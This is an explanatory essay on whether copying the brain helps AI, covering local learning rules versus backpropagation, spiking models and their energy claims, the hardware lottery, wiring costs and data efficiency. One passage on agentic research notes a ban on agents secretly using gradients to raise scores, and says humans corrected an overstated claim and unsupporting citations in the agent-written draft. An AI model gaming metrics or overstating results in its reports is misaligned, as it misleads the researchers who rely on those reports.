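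Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, used the method to train a ten-layer convolutional network on the full dataset of 1.28 million images. They nudged the network's output both towards the right answer and away from it. Its first guess was wrong for 33.8% of test images, compared with 32.4% when they trained the same network by backpropagation. The right label was missing from its top five guesses for 13.2% of images, compared with 12.2% with backpropagation. This top-five error was 14.0% when they used a single nudge in a random direction, which is easier to imagine in a brain.

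The gap on ImageNet shrank from more than 20 points in 2018 to about 1.5 in 2026, but the two experiments differ in more than the learning rule. Kerjan and colleagues used convolution, which Bartunov and colleagues had excluded. Their settling process still uses the forward weights in reverse and takes about as many iterations as the network has layers. They showed that a network can learn difficult tasks without a separate error channel, but not that it can meet every other objection at the same time.

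Rules that meet more of the objections have so far been tested only at small scale. In *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, Scardecchia (2025) devised a fully local rule for recurrent networks that does not approximate a gradient, and tested it on a harder version of MNIST. Inoue and colleagues combine a rule that strengthens connections between active units with random changes to the output weights, keeping the changes that reduce the error. Their networks reached 97.3% accuracy on MNIST and 46.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 98.5% and 55.3% for backpropagation. When they banned negative weights and used ten hidden layers, their rule reached 91.3% on MNIST while backpropagation fell to 11.4%, close to chance. This gap overstates backpropagation's weakness, because Wang and colleagues had trained networks under Dale's principle by gradient descent without such a collapse, after choosing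 the starting weights carefully.

### Where forward-forward loses

Wu and colleagues found that residual networks trained by backpropagation reached 95 to 96% on CIFAR-10, while forward-forward and its closest relatives reached only 31 to 42%. They give two reasons for the gap. All the layers learn at once, so each layer's inputs keep changing as the layers below it change. The deeper layers also come to respond to every image in much the same way, because they receive no signal about which differences between images matter to the final answer.

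They tested the second explanation by gradually relaxing the restriction on communication between layers. A 12-layer network can be trained as 12 separate blocks, or as fewer, larger blocks with gradients flowing freely inside each. Accuracy rose from 53.0% with 12 blocks to 58.1% with six, 67.6% with four, 72.2% with three, 76.2% with two and 78.7% with one. Ordinary backpropagation reached 85.7%. The restriction therefore accounts for about 26 of the 33 points by which forward-forward trails backpropagation, and the goodness objective accounts for the other 7.

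This fits the results on ImageNet, where learning rules do well when each layer receives a good estimate of how it affects the final error, by whatever route, and badly otherwise. The biological restrictions hurt performance to the extent that they block this information.

### Language models

Language is a harder test because a model must choose each token from tens of thousands. Wu and colleagues trained transformers of five sizes, with more text for the larger ones. They tested both forward-forward and a milder local method, in which every layer has its own classifier and learns to predict the next token directly. They measured perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain, so lower is better.

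| Weights | Backpropagation | Classifier at each layer | Forward-forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 138 | 166 | 516 |
| 16 million | 68 | 84 | 313 |
| 30 million | 48 | 64 | 275 |
| 51 million | 39 | 54 | 256 |
| 124 million | 28 | 42 | 258 |

Both local methods fall further behind as the models grow. The classifier method's perplexity goes from 1.2 to 1.5 times backpropagation's, and forward-forward's goes from 3.7 to 9.2 times. Extrapolating from these figures, one would expect local learning to be useless for large models.

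Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, got a very different result with a much less strict method. They divided 24-layer transformers into two or four modules and used ordinary backpropagation within each module but not between modules. Each module predicts the next token through a copy of the final module's readout, the matrix that turns activity into scores for tokens. The copy comes from the previous training step, so no module has to wait for another. This gives the early modules some information about the end of the network without sending them its errors.

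With 2 billion weights, the model trained by backpropagation had a perplexity of 20.9, the version with two modules 21.6 and the version with four 22.2. Their average scores on six tests of language understanding were 46.1%, 45.8% and 45.3%. As the models grew from 340 million to 2 billion weights, the relative gap in perplexity narrowed from 3.6% to 3.1% for two modules and from 11.2% to 6.1% for four. But all the models trained on 15 billion tokens, which is about seven per weight for the largest, while Chinchilla had 20, so nobody knows whether the gap would stay small in a full training run.

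Two other attempts show how much language models lose without good credit assignment. *Backpropagation-Free Trunk Training via the Split Forward Gradients* (2026) estimates gradients by changing many weights at once in a few random directions and measuring how the loss changes. A small language model trained this way reached a perplexity of 386.7, compared with 149.6 for backpropagation with the same settings and 75.5 for backpropagation with a better-tuned optimiser. The method used about a third less memory than backpropagation but took 3.2 times as long per step. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) describes a brain-inspired language model whose connections change as it reads. When trained without backpropagation through time, which carries errors back to earlier moments, the model could still model language to some extent but lost the ability to match concepts between languages. The researchers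 had not adapted the model to this kind of training, so a better result may be possible.

### Error diffusion and coding agents

Most of these rules don't follow Dale's principle, that a neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them. Error diffusion, which Isamu Kaneko described on a web page around 2000, follows it. Each layer has an excitatory and an inhibitory stream, and every learned weight is non-negative. A connection changes according to the activity coming in, the slope of the receiving unit's response, and an error signal sent from the output to the whole network. The original method had only one error signal, which is enough for yes-or-no questions.

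In *Diffusing Blame*, Yamada, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) extended it to many classes. They give each hidden unit the error of a single output, chosen by dividing the unit's number by the number of outputs and taking the remainder. With ten classes, hidden unit 23 always receives the error for class 3. This scheme needs neither copies of the forward weights nor random feedback matrices. The network reached 96.7% accuracy on MNIST and 61.7% on CIFAR-10. Direct feedback alignment without Dale's principle reached 97.6% and 69.1%.

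Yamada and colleagues interpret the difference as the performance currently lost by following Dale's principle, but the two methods also differ in their feedback, and error diffusion used about four times as many weights. In reinforcement learning, they did compare error diffusion with and without the principle. Following it increased the reward for controlling a simulated running animal called HalfCheetah (5,494 with the principle, 3,498 without it and 3,520 for backpropagation) but reduced the reward for controlling a simulated humanoid (6,670 with the principle, 9,804 without it and 8,478 for backpropagation).

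Coding agents did much of this research. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues built the system behind it at the Japanese company Sakana AI and describe it in *The Agentic Scientist* (October 2026). The researchers chose the topic, the starting method, the tests and the conditions that any solution had to meet. One condition banned hidden credit assignment, meaning that the agents could not secretly use automatic differentiation or reversed forward weights to get a better score. Within those limits, the agents devised the remainder scheme and three adjustments that made training stable. Without the adjustments, the network reached only 50.4% accuracy on MNIST and 11.6% on CIFAR-10.

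The agents also tested which adjustments mattered and found that this depended on the task. Removing the wider response curves lowered accuracy by 71 points on MNIST and 15 on CIFAR-10. Removing the step that subtracts each class's average error from its error signal lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points on MNIST but 48 on CIFAR-10. A researcher who tested only on MNIST would have seen little reason to keep the subtraction step, which mattered most on CIFAR-10, the harder task.

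People then moved the method to reinforcement learning, checked the code against the tables, and corrected the draft. They replaced a claim that error diffusion "significantly exceeds" backpropagation with a claim that it performs on par, and removed citations that did not support the text. The ALIFE 2026 conference accepted the paper as a talk. One reviewer recommended strong acceptance, one weak acceptance, and one weak rejection.

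The accuracy on CIFAR-10 is still far below backpropagation's. But the project is relevant to the complaint that brain-inspired designs do worse partly because few people work on them. An AI agent can spend days tuning an unfashionable rule while using little human time, which will make it easier to tell whether the rule is flawed or has just been neglected.

### Do brains approximate backpropagation?

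These comparisons assume that the brain does nothing like backpropagation. Lillicrap and colleagues, again including Hinton, dispute this in *Backpropagation and the Brain* (2020). They agree that the brain does not run the textbook algorithm, but they propose that the cortex's many feedback connections change the activity of earlier neurons in a way that carries the error. A neuron would compare its activity before and after the feedback arrives and adjust its synapses according to the difference, so the network would need no separate channel for errors. The same thing happens in the predictive coding example, where the hidden activity moves from 0.5 to 0.9 when the output moves to the right answer, and this difference of 0.4 causes $w_1$ to rise.

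Details of real neurons missing from the critics' simple models may also help. Pyramidal neurons, the most common type in the cortex, have one set of dendrites near the cell body and another at the end of a long trunk. Konrad Kording in 2001, and later Blake Richards and colleagues, built models in which the near dendrites receive the forward signal and the far ones receive the feedback, so one cell handles both at once. Roelfsema's group combined a feedback signal from attention with a general release of dopamine and obtained essentially the same equations as backpropagation, but learning was two to three times slower.

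If this is right, backpropagation seemed implausible in 1989 partly because so little was known about neurons. The models show that a brain could approximate backpropagation, not that it does. Quanta Magazine reported in 2021 that direct evidence for any of these mechanisms remained elusive, and Bengio thought something was still missing.

Some evidence has since come from *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (2023), in which Valerio Francioni and colleagues trained mice to turn a pattern on a screen by changing the activity of a few chosen neurons. Some of these neurons turned the pattern towards the target and others turned it away. The signals in their far dendrites carried information about errors and rewards, and the sign of each signal depended on which way the neuron turned the pattern. Each neuron therefore received its own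 signal, as credit assignment requires, instead of a general signal of success or failure. The result does not single out backpropagation, because target propagation would also produce individual signals.

Other researchers think the brain has a better method than backpropagation for assigning credit. Yuhang Song and colleagues, in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (2024), argue that neurons first settle into the activity they should have had and only then change their synapses, as in predictive coding. In their example, a bear that sees a river expects to hear the water and smell salmon. If an ear injury stops it hearing the water, backpropagation would also weaken its expectation of the smell, because both expectations depend on the same hidden units. If the neurons settle first, the hidden units can stay as they were while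 only the connection to hearing changes.

Experimenters may be able to decide between these proposals. Daniel Yamins and colleagues analysed 1,056 artificial networks and found that they could identify a network's learning rule from the activity of some of its units over time. If the method works on recordings from animals, it would test the claim about brains directly, which ImageNet scores cannot do.

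### Choosing a learning rule for performance

Backpropagation is the better choice for a builder who only wants performance. No rule that meets the main biological objections has beaten it on a large task, and those that come close mostly approximate its gradient, using more computation. Al Mubasher and Awad also find that the largest systems all train by gradients or something close to them. There is also a historical case against making biological plausibility a requirement. If engineers had treated Crick's objection as binding in 1989, they would have had no good way to train a deep network on ImageNet until about 2019.

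Local learning can still have practical benefits unrelated to brains. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) notes that layers exchange less information, can update in parallel, and may use less energy on suitable hardware. Backpropagation has to store every layer's activity until the error returns, and Yin and colleagues measured how much memory can be saved by dropping that requirement. For a model with 1.3 billion weights, peak memory per chip fell from 48.9 gigabytes to 32.7 with two modules and 20.9 with four. When they spread a model's layers over several chips, the freed memory let them process up to 1.44 times as much text per second. In ordinary training, with a copy of the model on every chip, there was little or no gain in speed, and the largest model ran 14% slower with two modules and 26% slower with four.

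Developers who are short of memory, or whose chips communicate slowly, therefore have a reason to try modules that learn separately. It makes sense to use only a few. Yin and colleagues stopped at four because eight would have added 89% to the computation for each token in their smallest model. A strictly local rule would have needed at least 24 modules.

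## How much do computer chips decide which designs win?

The value of a network design, like that of a method that saves memory, depends on the machine it runs on. Engineers have run nearly all their experiments on graphics chips, so dense networks trained by backpropagation may have beaten designs closer to the brain because they suited those chips better.

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gave this argument its name. A research idea wins the lottery if it succeeds because it fits the available hardware and software, and "not because the idea is superior to alternative research directions". Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks by the 1980s, but ordinary processors handled one instruction at a time, and training soon filled their single channel to memory. In the 2000s researchers began to train networks on graphics chips,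 which were built for video games and contain many simple processors that work in parallel. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

In that case the hardware held back the more brain-like idea. Hooker recalls that essays from the early 1980s had already used biological evidence to argue that neural networks would need massively parallel machines. She worries that hardware is now holding back other ideas in the same way. She cites a 2019 paper by Paul Barham and Michael Isard on capsule networks, an image-recognition design in which groups of units send their output to whichever later groups agree with it. These operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for multiplying matrices. A new chip would have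 cost $30–80 million and taken two to three years to develop. Manufacturers want a use that will last more than three years, so they build for designs that are already popular.

Hooker's argument qualifies "The Bitter Lesson". General methods that use ever more computation may win in the long run, but they have to use the kind of computation that available chips provide, as the transformer did with its parallel processing.

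She concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Capsule networks might have failed anyway. The word "lottery" also fits the 2000s better than the present, since companies now spend tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres and design their own chips. If another design seemed likely to cut their electricity bills by nine-tenths, the price of a new chip would not stop them. Spiking networks are supposed to save roughly that much, so they are a good test of the argument.

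### Why graphics chips suit dense networks

Fetching a number from memory takes a chip far more time and energy than multiplying it, so an efficient program uses each number many times after fetching it. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications, but the matrices and the result contain only three million numbers, and each input number is used in 1,000 multiplications. Multiplying one of those matrices by a single column of numbers takes a million multiplications and uses each number in the matrix only once. A graphics chip can do hundreds of operations in the time it takes to fetch one number, so in the second case it spends most of its time waiting for data.

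Sparse activity makes this worse. If only one unit in ten is active, a network could in principle skip nine-tenths of the work, but a typical graphics chip runs its processors in groups of 32 that all carry out the same instruction. If only three of the 32 have work to do, the group takes as long as if all of them did. The weights of the active units are also scattered through memory, and because the chip fetches memory in blocks, it fetches many weights it doesn't need. Engineers can get around this by making whole blocks of a network inactive together, but neurons in the brain don't go inactive in such blocks.

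The brain would gain much less from dense arithmetic. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) report in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* that a neuron in the areas involved in learning and memory receives inputs from about 10,000 others and is silent most of the time. A million units would need about a trillion connections if each were connected to all the others, but only 10 billion if each had 10,000 inputs.

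### Spiking neurons and surrogate gradients

A spiking network is meant to exploit this silence. Its usual unit, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, keeps a running voltage $v$ that rises with each input and leaks away in between. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, give the standard equations, which for a neuron that resets to zero after firing are

$$v_{t+1} = \lambda(1-s_t)\,v_t + x_{t+1}, \qquad s_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v_t \ge V_{\text{th}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

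Here $x$ is the input, $\lambda$ is the fraction of the voltage that remains after each step, $V_{\text{th}}$ is the threshold, and $s_t$ is 1 when the neuron fires. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a threshold of 1 and a constant input of 0.6, the voltage rises from zero to 0.6, then to $0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9$, then to $0.45 + 0.6 = 1.05$, and the neuron fires. The voltage then returns to zero and the cycle repeats, so the neuron fires every third step. With an input of 0.4, the voltage approaches 0.8 and the neuron never fires.

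A silent neuron sends nothing, so the neurons it connects to have nothing to compute. When it fires, it sends a 1. Multiplying a weight by 1 gives the weight itself, so the receiving neuron only has to add, which takes less energy than multiplying.

Spiking neurons are hard to train for the same reason as the on-off units of 1943. Their output changes in jumps, so the gradient is either zero or infinite, and backpropagation can use neither. In the example, any input between about 0.57 and 0.67 produces a spike at every third step, so raising the input from 0.60 to 0.61 doesn't change the output and the gradient is zero. At 0.67 the neuron starts to spike at every second step, and the gradient there is infinite.

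Surrogate gradients get round this by using two different functions. The network fires ordinary all-or-nothing spikes on the forward pass, but on the backward pass the program replaces the slope of the spike with that of a smooth curve, for example

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial v} \approx \frac{1}{\left(1 + k\,|v - V_{\text{th}}|\right)^2}$$

With $k = 10$, a voltage of 0.9 gives a slope of 0.25 and a voltage of 0.6 gives 0.04. A neuron that nearly fired therefore changes its weights much more than one that was far from firing. The result points in a useful direction often enough for training to work, even though it is not the true gradient of the network's loss. The method makes the neurons more biologically plausible but not the learning, because it still sends errors backward through the network and through time.

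The other route avoids the problem by training an ordinary network first, then converting it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that conversion preserves accuracy, but the converted network is slow because it typically needs many time steps to approximate the original network's activity.

### Spiking language models

SpikingBrain, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, uses conversion at a large scale. Pan, Feng and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary transformer, replaced its attention with more efficient forms and continued training on about 150 billion tokens. They also simplified the neuron by removing the leak and making it convert its input into a whole number of spikes in a single step. On a graphics chip these spike counts stay as integers, and they become trains of spikes only on hardware that can use them. Rounding activity to integers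 is also a common way to make ordinary networks more efficient, so the resemblance to a biological neuron is fairly weak.

Using spikes and 8-bit weights lowered the average score on seven tests only slightly, from 70.0% to 68.8% for the model with 7 billion weights and from 73.0% to 71.3% for the one with 76 billion. The smaller model also produced the first token of its answer to a million-token prompt 26.5 times as fast as Qwen2.5. That speedup came from the new forms of attention, which work without spikes.

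*SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) converted a newer transformer, Qwen3-4B, into a model with 5 billion weights. On eight tests the original averaged 65.9%, the converted model 63.9%, and the version with spikes 63.5%, so most of the loss came from changing the architecture. The gap was wider on hard problems. On a 2024 mathematics competition, with both models reasoning step by step, Qwen3-4B solved 77% of the problems and the converted model solved 33%. The converted model was then trained on solutions it wrote itself, learning to match the probabilities that a Qwen model gave to each token, and its score rose to 47%. The researchers blame the gap on a shortage of difficult examples in their training data.

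These models got most of their ability from transformers that other people had trained in the usual way. They show that a trained transformer still works after being converted into a spiking network, but not that a spiking network could have learned as much from scratch.

### Estimated savings

Pan, Feng and colleagues calculated that spikes use 97.7% less energy than ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. They multiplied the average number of spikes per value, 1.13, by the energy of adding an 8-bit number, 0.03 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The result was 0.034 picojoules, compared with 1.5 picojoules for a 16-bit multiplication and addition. Against 8-bit multiplication, a more demanding comparison, the saving was 85.2%. They acknowledge that these figures rest on "idealized assumptions" about the hardware.

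Most papers on spiking transformers count operations in this way. *BiSpikCLM* (2026), for example, estimates that a spiking language model with 125 million weights uses 9.4 millijoules per sample, while an ordinary one uses 126 millijoules. The spiking model kept over 93% of the ordinary model's accuracy. *SpikeBill* (Oh and Lee, 2026) surveyed 17 papers on spiking transformers and language models. Thirteen counted operations, and none reported a measurement on neuromorphic chips, which compute in ways borrowed from nervous systems.

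Counting operations leaves out most of what such a chip does. Oh and Lee built a simulator that adds the missing energy use and applied it to three published image classifiers, assuming they ran on Intel's neuromorphic chip Loihi 2. The table gives millijoules per image, and each row includes the energy counted in the rows above it.

| Costs included | SDT V1 | Spikingformer | SDT V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
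| Estimate in the original paper | 4.5 | 7.5 | 32.8 |
| Additions, counted as a chip does them | 8.5 | 7.4 | 24.2 |
| Reading each weight from memory | 185 | 158 | 588 |
| Updating neurons and sending spikes | 249 | 221 | 721 |
| Power the chips draw regardless of activity | 353 | 317 | 970 |

The final energy figures are 30 to 78 times the published ones, mostly because every spike that reaches a neuron makes the chip read a weight, which takes about 26 times as much energy as adding it. The ranking also changes, with SDT V1 using more energy than Spikingformer instead of less. Even under assumptions too favourable for any real chip to meet, the models would need at least 10 times the published energy.

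Oh and Lee also simulated these figures rather than measuring them on a chip. When they checked their settings for Loihi 2 against published measurements, the simulator matched two workloads but underestimated the power of a third by a factor of 11 to 22. An error in that direction doesn't support the original estimates. But estimates for ordinary networks often leave out memory too, and Oh and Lee did not recalculate those, so the table can't show which kind of network uses less energy.

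Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, modelled the energy use of spiking and ordinary networks, pairing each spiking network with an ordinary one that represents equally fine differences. For example, a neuron that can fire up to five times in five steps has six possible outputs, which an ordinary unit can represent with three bits. The ordinary network fetches each weight once, while the spiking one fetches it again for every spike. On typical neuromorphic hardware, the spiking network used less energy only if its neurons fired in fewer than 5.7% of the steps, or about 0.29 times in five steps. SpikingBrain's average of 1.13 spikes per value is well above that, but the limit does not apply to it directly because its spikes follow a more compact code.

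Pan, Zhuang and colleagues designed a circuit for multiplying matrices with spikes and simulated it gate by gate, rather than only counting operations. In the simulation, it used 46 to 48% less power than a similar circuit for 8-bit multiplication. That would be a useful saving, but it is well below the 85% that the earlier operation count gave for the same kind of comparison, and it covers one part of a chip that nobody has manufactured.

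### Measured savings

Spiking models can run slower and use more energy than ordinary ones on graphics chips, as we would expect from Hooker's argument. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) compares a spiking language model with 194 million weights to a version of GPT-2 with 201 million on the same graphics card. The spiking model generated 23 tokens per second and GPT-2 generated 92. The spiking model drew less power, but it took four times as long per token and so used about three times as much energy. The energy figure is rough because the researchers read the power once after each run.

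If hardware were the only problem, spiking models should do far better on neuromorphic chips, but there are few measurements for language models. The best known come from Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025). *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* adapts a recurrent language model with 370 million weights, each of which is either zero or plus or minus a single fixed value. Loihi 2 has 120 cores that store their own weights, so the chip does not have to fetch them from distant memory. The model used 405 millijoules per token and generated 41.5 tokens per second. A transformer of similar size on a small graphics chip for portable devices used at least 719 millijoules per token and generated about 15 tokens per second.

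That is a saving of a little under half, but Abreu and colleagues call the results preliminary and partly estimated them. The transformers ran at 16-bit precision, while Loihi 2 stored 8-bit weights, so not all of the saving comes from the chip. Their model was also less capable, averaging 39.6% on six language tests, compared with 51.1% for a Qwen model with 500 million weights. Its units pass on graded values of up to 16 bits, so the experiment is more a test of keeping weights close to the processor than of spikes.

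Nvidia's H100, a large data-centre chip, used far less energy per token when it could process many tokens at once. When it ran the same model for a single user, writing one token at a time, it needed about 10,000 millijoules per token, roughly 25 times as much as Loihi 2. When it read a 16,000-token prompt in parallel, it needed 0.9 millijoules per token, while Loihi 2 needed 3.7. Data centres get some of this benefit when writing by serving many users together, because each weight they fetch is used for all of them. A phone or a robot usually has one user, so it is a more promising place for neuromorphic chips.

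Even on neuromorphic chips, the energy savings depend on the job. *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) reports measurements from SpiNNaker2, a neuromorphic chip with 152 processing elements. Communicating with the chip took 10 to 100 times as much energy as communicating with an ordinary processor or a graphics card, and this overhead dominated the energy use in short runs. The researchers expect the chip to do better when it runs continuously.

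So the hardware lottery explains part of why spiking networks lost. Graphics chips put them at a disadvantage, but moving a small language model to a neuromorphic chip has so far produced a saving of about half, not the tenfold savings in the estimates. Neuromorphic chips have received far less funding and tuning than graphics chips, so they may have more room to improve.

### Twenty watts

People usually expect more because of the brain, which Chiel and colleagues estimate uses about 20 watts, less than a millionth of the power of the largest supercomputer.

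Developers rarely publish how much energy training takes, but Meta reported that training the largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, took 30.8 million hours on chips rated at 700 watts each. That comes to about 21.6 gigawatt-hours, enough to run the brains of about 6,000 people from birth to the age of 20.

Running a model, by contrast, can take less energy than a human brain uses to do similar work. In *Measuring the Environmental Impact of Delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), Cooper Elsworth and colleagues at Google estimated that the median text prompt to the company's Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds. If a person needs ten minutes to write a similar answer, their brain alone uses about 14 times as much energy as Gemini did. Long tasks for AI agents take far more energy than a median prompt, but they also replace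 more human work.

The training figure leaves out cooling, failed experiments and the smaller models that engineers trained first. The brain's figure leaves out the evolution that shaped it and the rest of the body, which uses roughly four times as much energy as the brain. Millions of people can also share one trained model, whereas each brain has to learn for itself. In the brain's favor, its 20 watts cover seeing, moving, staying alive and learning all at once, and a language model does none of these while it answers a prompt. The brain proves that a physical system can be intelligent on 20 watts, but engineers can't work out which of its features to copy from the ratio of the two figures.

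### Networks that pay for their wiring

Another approach is to give a network the brain's physical constraints and let training find the solutions. Akarca's essay *AI needs the constraints of the human brain* starts from the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal's proposal, made over a century ago, that nervous systems economise on material, space and time. By contrast, the units in an ordinary artificial network have no positions, so no connection is longer or uses more material than another.

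Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues gave them positions in *Spatially Embedded Recurrent Neural Networks Reveal Widespread Links Between Structural and Functional Neuroscience Findings* (2023). They arranged 100 recurrent units in a three-dimensional box and trained them to remember the location of a goal and then choose a step towards it. The network minimised

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \gamma \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}|\, d_{ij}\, c_{ij}$$

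where $L_{\text{task}}$ measures errors on the task, $w_{ij}$ is the weight between two units, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, $c_{ij}$ measures how easily signals pass between them through the whole network, and $\gamma$ sets how much the wiring costs. A connection of the same strength costs twice as much if it is twice as long.

The networks learned the task and came to resemble brains in several ways. They formed modules, groups of units with many connections inside and few outside, but a signal could get from any unit to any other in a few steps. Units with similar roles ended up near one another, and many units responded to both the goal and the available choices. Networks trained with a penalty on the strength of their connections but not on the length showed this combination less clearly.

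Some of this follows almost directly from the penalty, since a network penalized for distance will keep most of its connections short. The mixed responses are more surprising, because the formula has no term for them. The result is most useful for explaining brains, as it suggests that several features neuroscientists had studied separately may have a common cause. It is weak evidence about capability, because we can infer little about a language model from 100 units on one simple task.

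The closest tests on larger networks used a different penalty. In *TopoNets* (2025), Mayukh Deb, Mainak Deb and Apurva Ratan Murty encouraged neighbouring units to have similar weights in standard image classifiers and in language models of around 100 million weights. Units with similar functions clustered together, with little loss of performance. This shows that larger networks can have a brain-like layout and perform nearly as well, but the study did not test a penalty on wiring, and even its language models were tiny by current standards.

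### Different costs

Brains and digital chips store weights and send signals differently, so a good solution for one may be a bad solution for the other. A synapse stores a weight where the brain uses it, so the brain doesn't have to fetch it. A digital chip usually keeps its weights in a separate memory, so it is more efficient to fetch each weight once and use it for many inputs, as dense multiplication does. An axon runs directly to its targets, so a spike needs no address. On a digital chip, the spike becomes a message that has to carry its destination through a shared network. For this reason, Yan and colleagues assume that scattered signals take more energy per bit than dense ones.

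Neuromorphic chips have some of the brain's disadvantages as well as its advantages. For example, convolutional networks benefit less from sharing filters, because cores that store their own weights each need a copy of the filters. In one of Oh and Lee's simulations, this copying spread an image classifier over 506 chips, though 32 could have held its neurons and weights. Half the energy then went to the power those chips draw whether or not they are active.

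Chiel and colleagues cite a calculation that mimicking a human brain in full detail on present hardware would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. They still expect neuroscience to make AI more efficient. In *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) also look to neuroscience for efficiency, but recommend "biologically informed engineering" over imitation for its own sake.

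Both brains and chips use a lot of energy to move information a long way, and both waste energy on unnecessary activity. *Modern Neuromorphic AI* (2026) points out that mainstream language models can now run with activity rounded to as few as 4 bits, and that some of the best sequence models carry an internal state from one step to the next, as neuromorphic models do. Engineers can adopt such features because they save energy on existing chips. Engineers could also borrow the wiring penalty and replace distances in a model brain with the measured energy needed to move data across a real chip.

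## Would copying the brain let AI learn from less data?

Children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025).

Newer models use even more. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the training data for its largest models as about 36 trillion tokens. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, so that comes to about 27 trillion words. If a child hears 100 million words by adolescence, the ratio is

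$$\frac{27\times 10^{12}}{10^{8}} = 270{,}000$$

The same calculation gives a ratio of about 10,000 for Chinchilla, from 2022. These ratios are rough, particularly for Qwen3, which was trained on text in 119 languages whose words split into tokens differently.

This gap may be the best argument for studying the brain. Children learn to talk from 100 million words, so a way to do it exists. Whether engineers could use it depends on where the child's advantage comes from. A better learning rule would be worth copying, but a new rule alone won't close the gap if the advantage comes from the child's other senses or from what evolution built in before birth.

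### What the word count leaves out

Some of Qwen3's extra data taught it things that children don't learn, such as organic chemistry, tax law and programming. A fairer test would train a network on as many words as a child gets and measure how well it learns the language.

Children also learn from much more than words. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein point out in *Direct-fit to nature* (2020) that a text model learns only from the preceding words, without the actions, sights and social cues that people have. A child who hears "cup" is often looking at a cup or holding one.

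Yann LeCun has estimated how much data arrives through the eyes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he takes the optic nerves to carry about 20 megabytes per second, which gives

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 20\ \text{MB} \approx 1.2\times 10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

Qwen3's training text is roughly $1.4\times 10^{14}$ bytes, at about four bytes per token. By this count, the child has taken in eight times as much data as the model.

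But what a child sees at one moment is nearly the same as what it saw a moment before, so most of those bytes add very little. Children who are born blind also learn to talk, so sight can't be the main reason that children need so few words. Blind children still have touch, movement and people who answer them, but these are much harder to quantify.

### Zador and the genome

Anthony Zador thinks the comparison leaves out evolution. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), he argues that most animal behaviour does not come from clever learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by another species still digs its own species' kind of burrow.

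Learning matters too, but in his view it builds on innate structure. For example, young rats form a map of space in the hippocampus the first time they explore outside the nest. They are born with the tendency to make such maps but have to learn the map of each particular place.

An artificial network starts with random weights, so its training has to accomplish what both evolution and childhood learning do for a brain. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name as "supervised learning." On this view, a fair count of a child's training data would include its ancestors' experience over hundreds of millions of years.

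Whatever evolution learned, however, has to fit into the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record, so the genome can hold at most

$$3\times 10^{9} \times 2 = 6\times 10^{9}\ \text{bits} \approx 0.75\ \text{gigabytes}$$

Zador takes the brain to have about $10^{11}$ neurons and $10^{14}$ synapses. To specify where one synapse leads, the genome would have to pick out one neuron among $10^{11}$, which takes $\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37$ bits. A full list of connections would therefore need

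$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7\times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

or about 600,000 times as much as the genome can hold, even if no part of it were needed for the rest of the body. *Lost in translation* uses a much lower estimate of one bit per synapse, and the genome is still too small by a factor of almost 17,000.

The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring the brain instead of a list of connections. A rule as short as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. Some small animals could manage with a list. The worm *C. elegans*, for example, has only 302 neurons, so a table of every possible connection between them would take about 90,000 bits, far less than its genome can hold.

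Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and thinks it may be useful, because a genome with no room for details has to keep whatever works in many situations. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) similarly describes evolution as lossy compression that keeps the regularities in what an animal's ancestors experienced and discards the rest.

The genome's capacity also limits how much evolution can explain. The largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion weights, which take up 470 gigabytes at 16 bits each, over 600 times what the genome can hold. A child therefore cannot inherit nearly as many facts as a language model learns from its text. But a child can inherit a good learning rule and good assumptions about what to look for, which researchers call inductive biases. These can take little information to specify and still greatly reduce the data needed for learning, as a convolutional network's shared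 filters do.

If that is right, engineers need only find a few good rules rather than repeat hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Zador hopes that maps of cortical wiring will reveal some. His calculation proves that such rules exist for wiring a brain, but not that they explain why children learn language quickly or that they would help a network made of very different parts.

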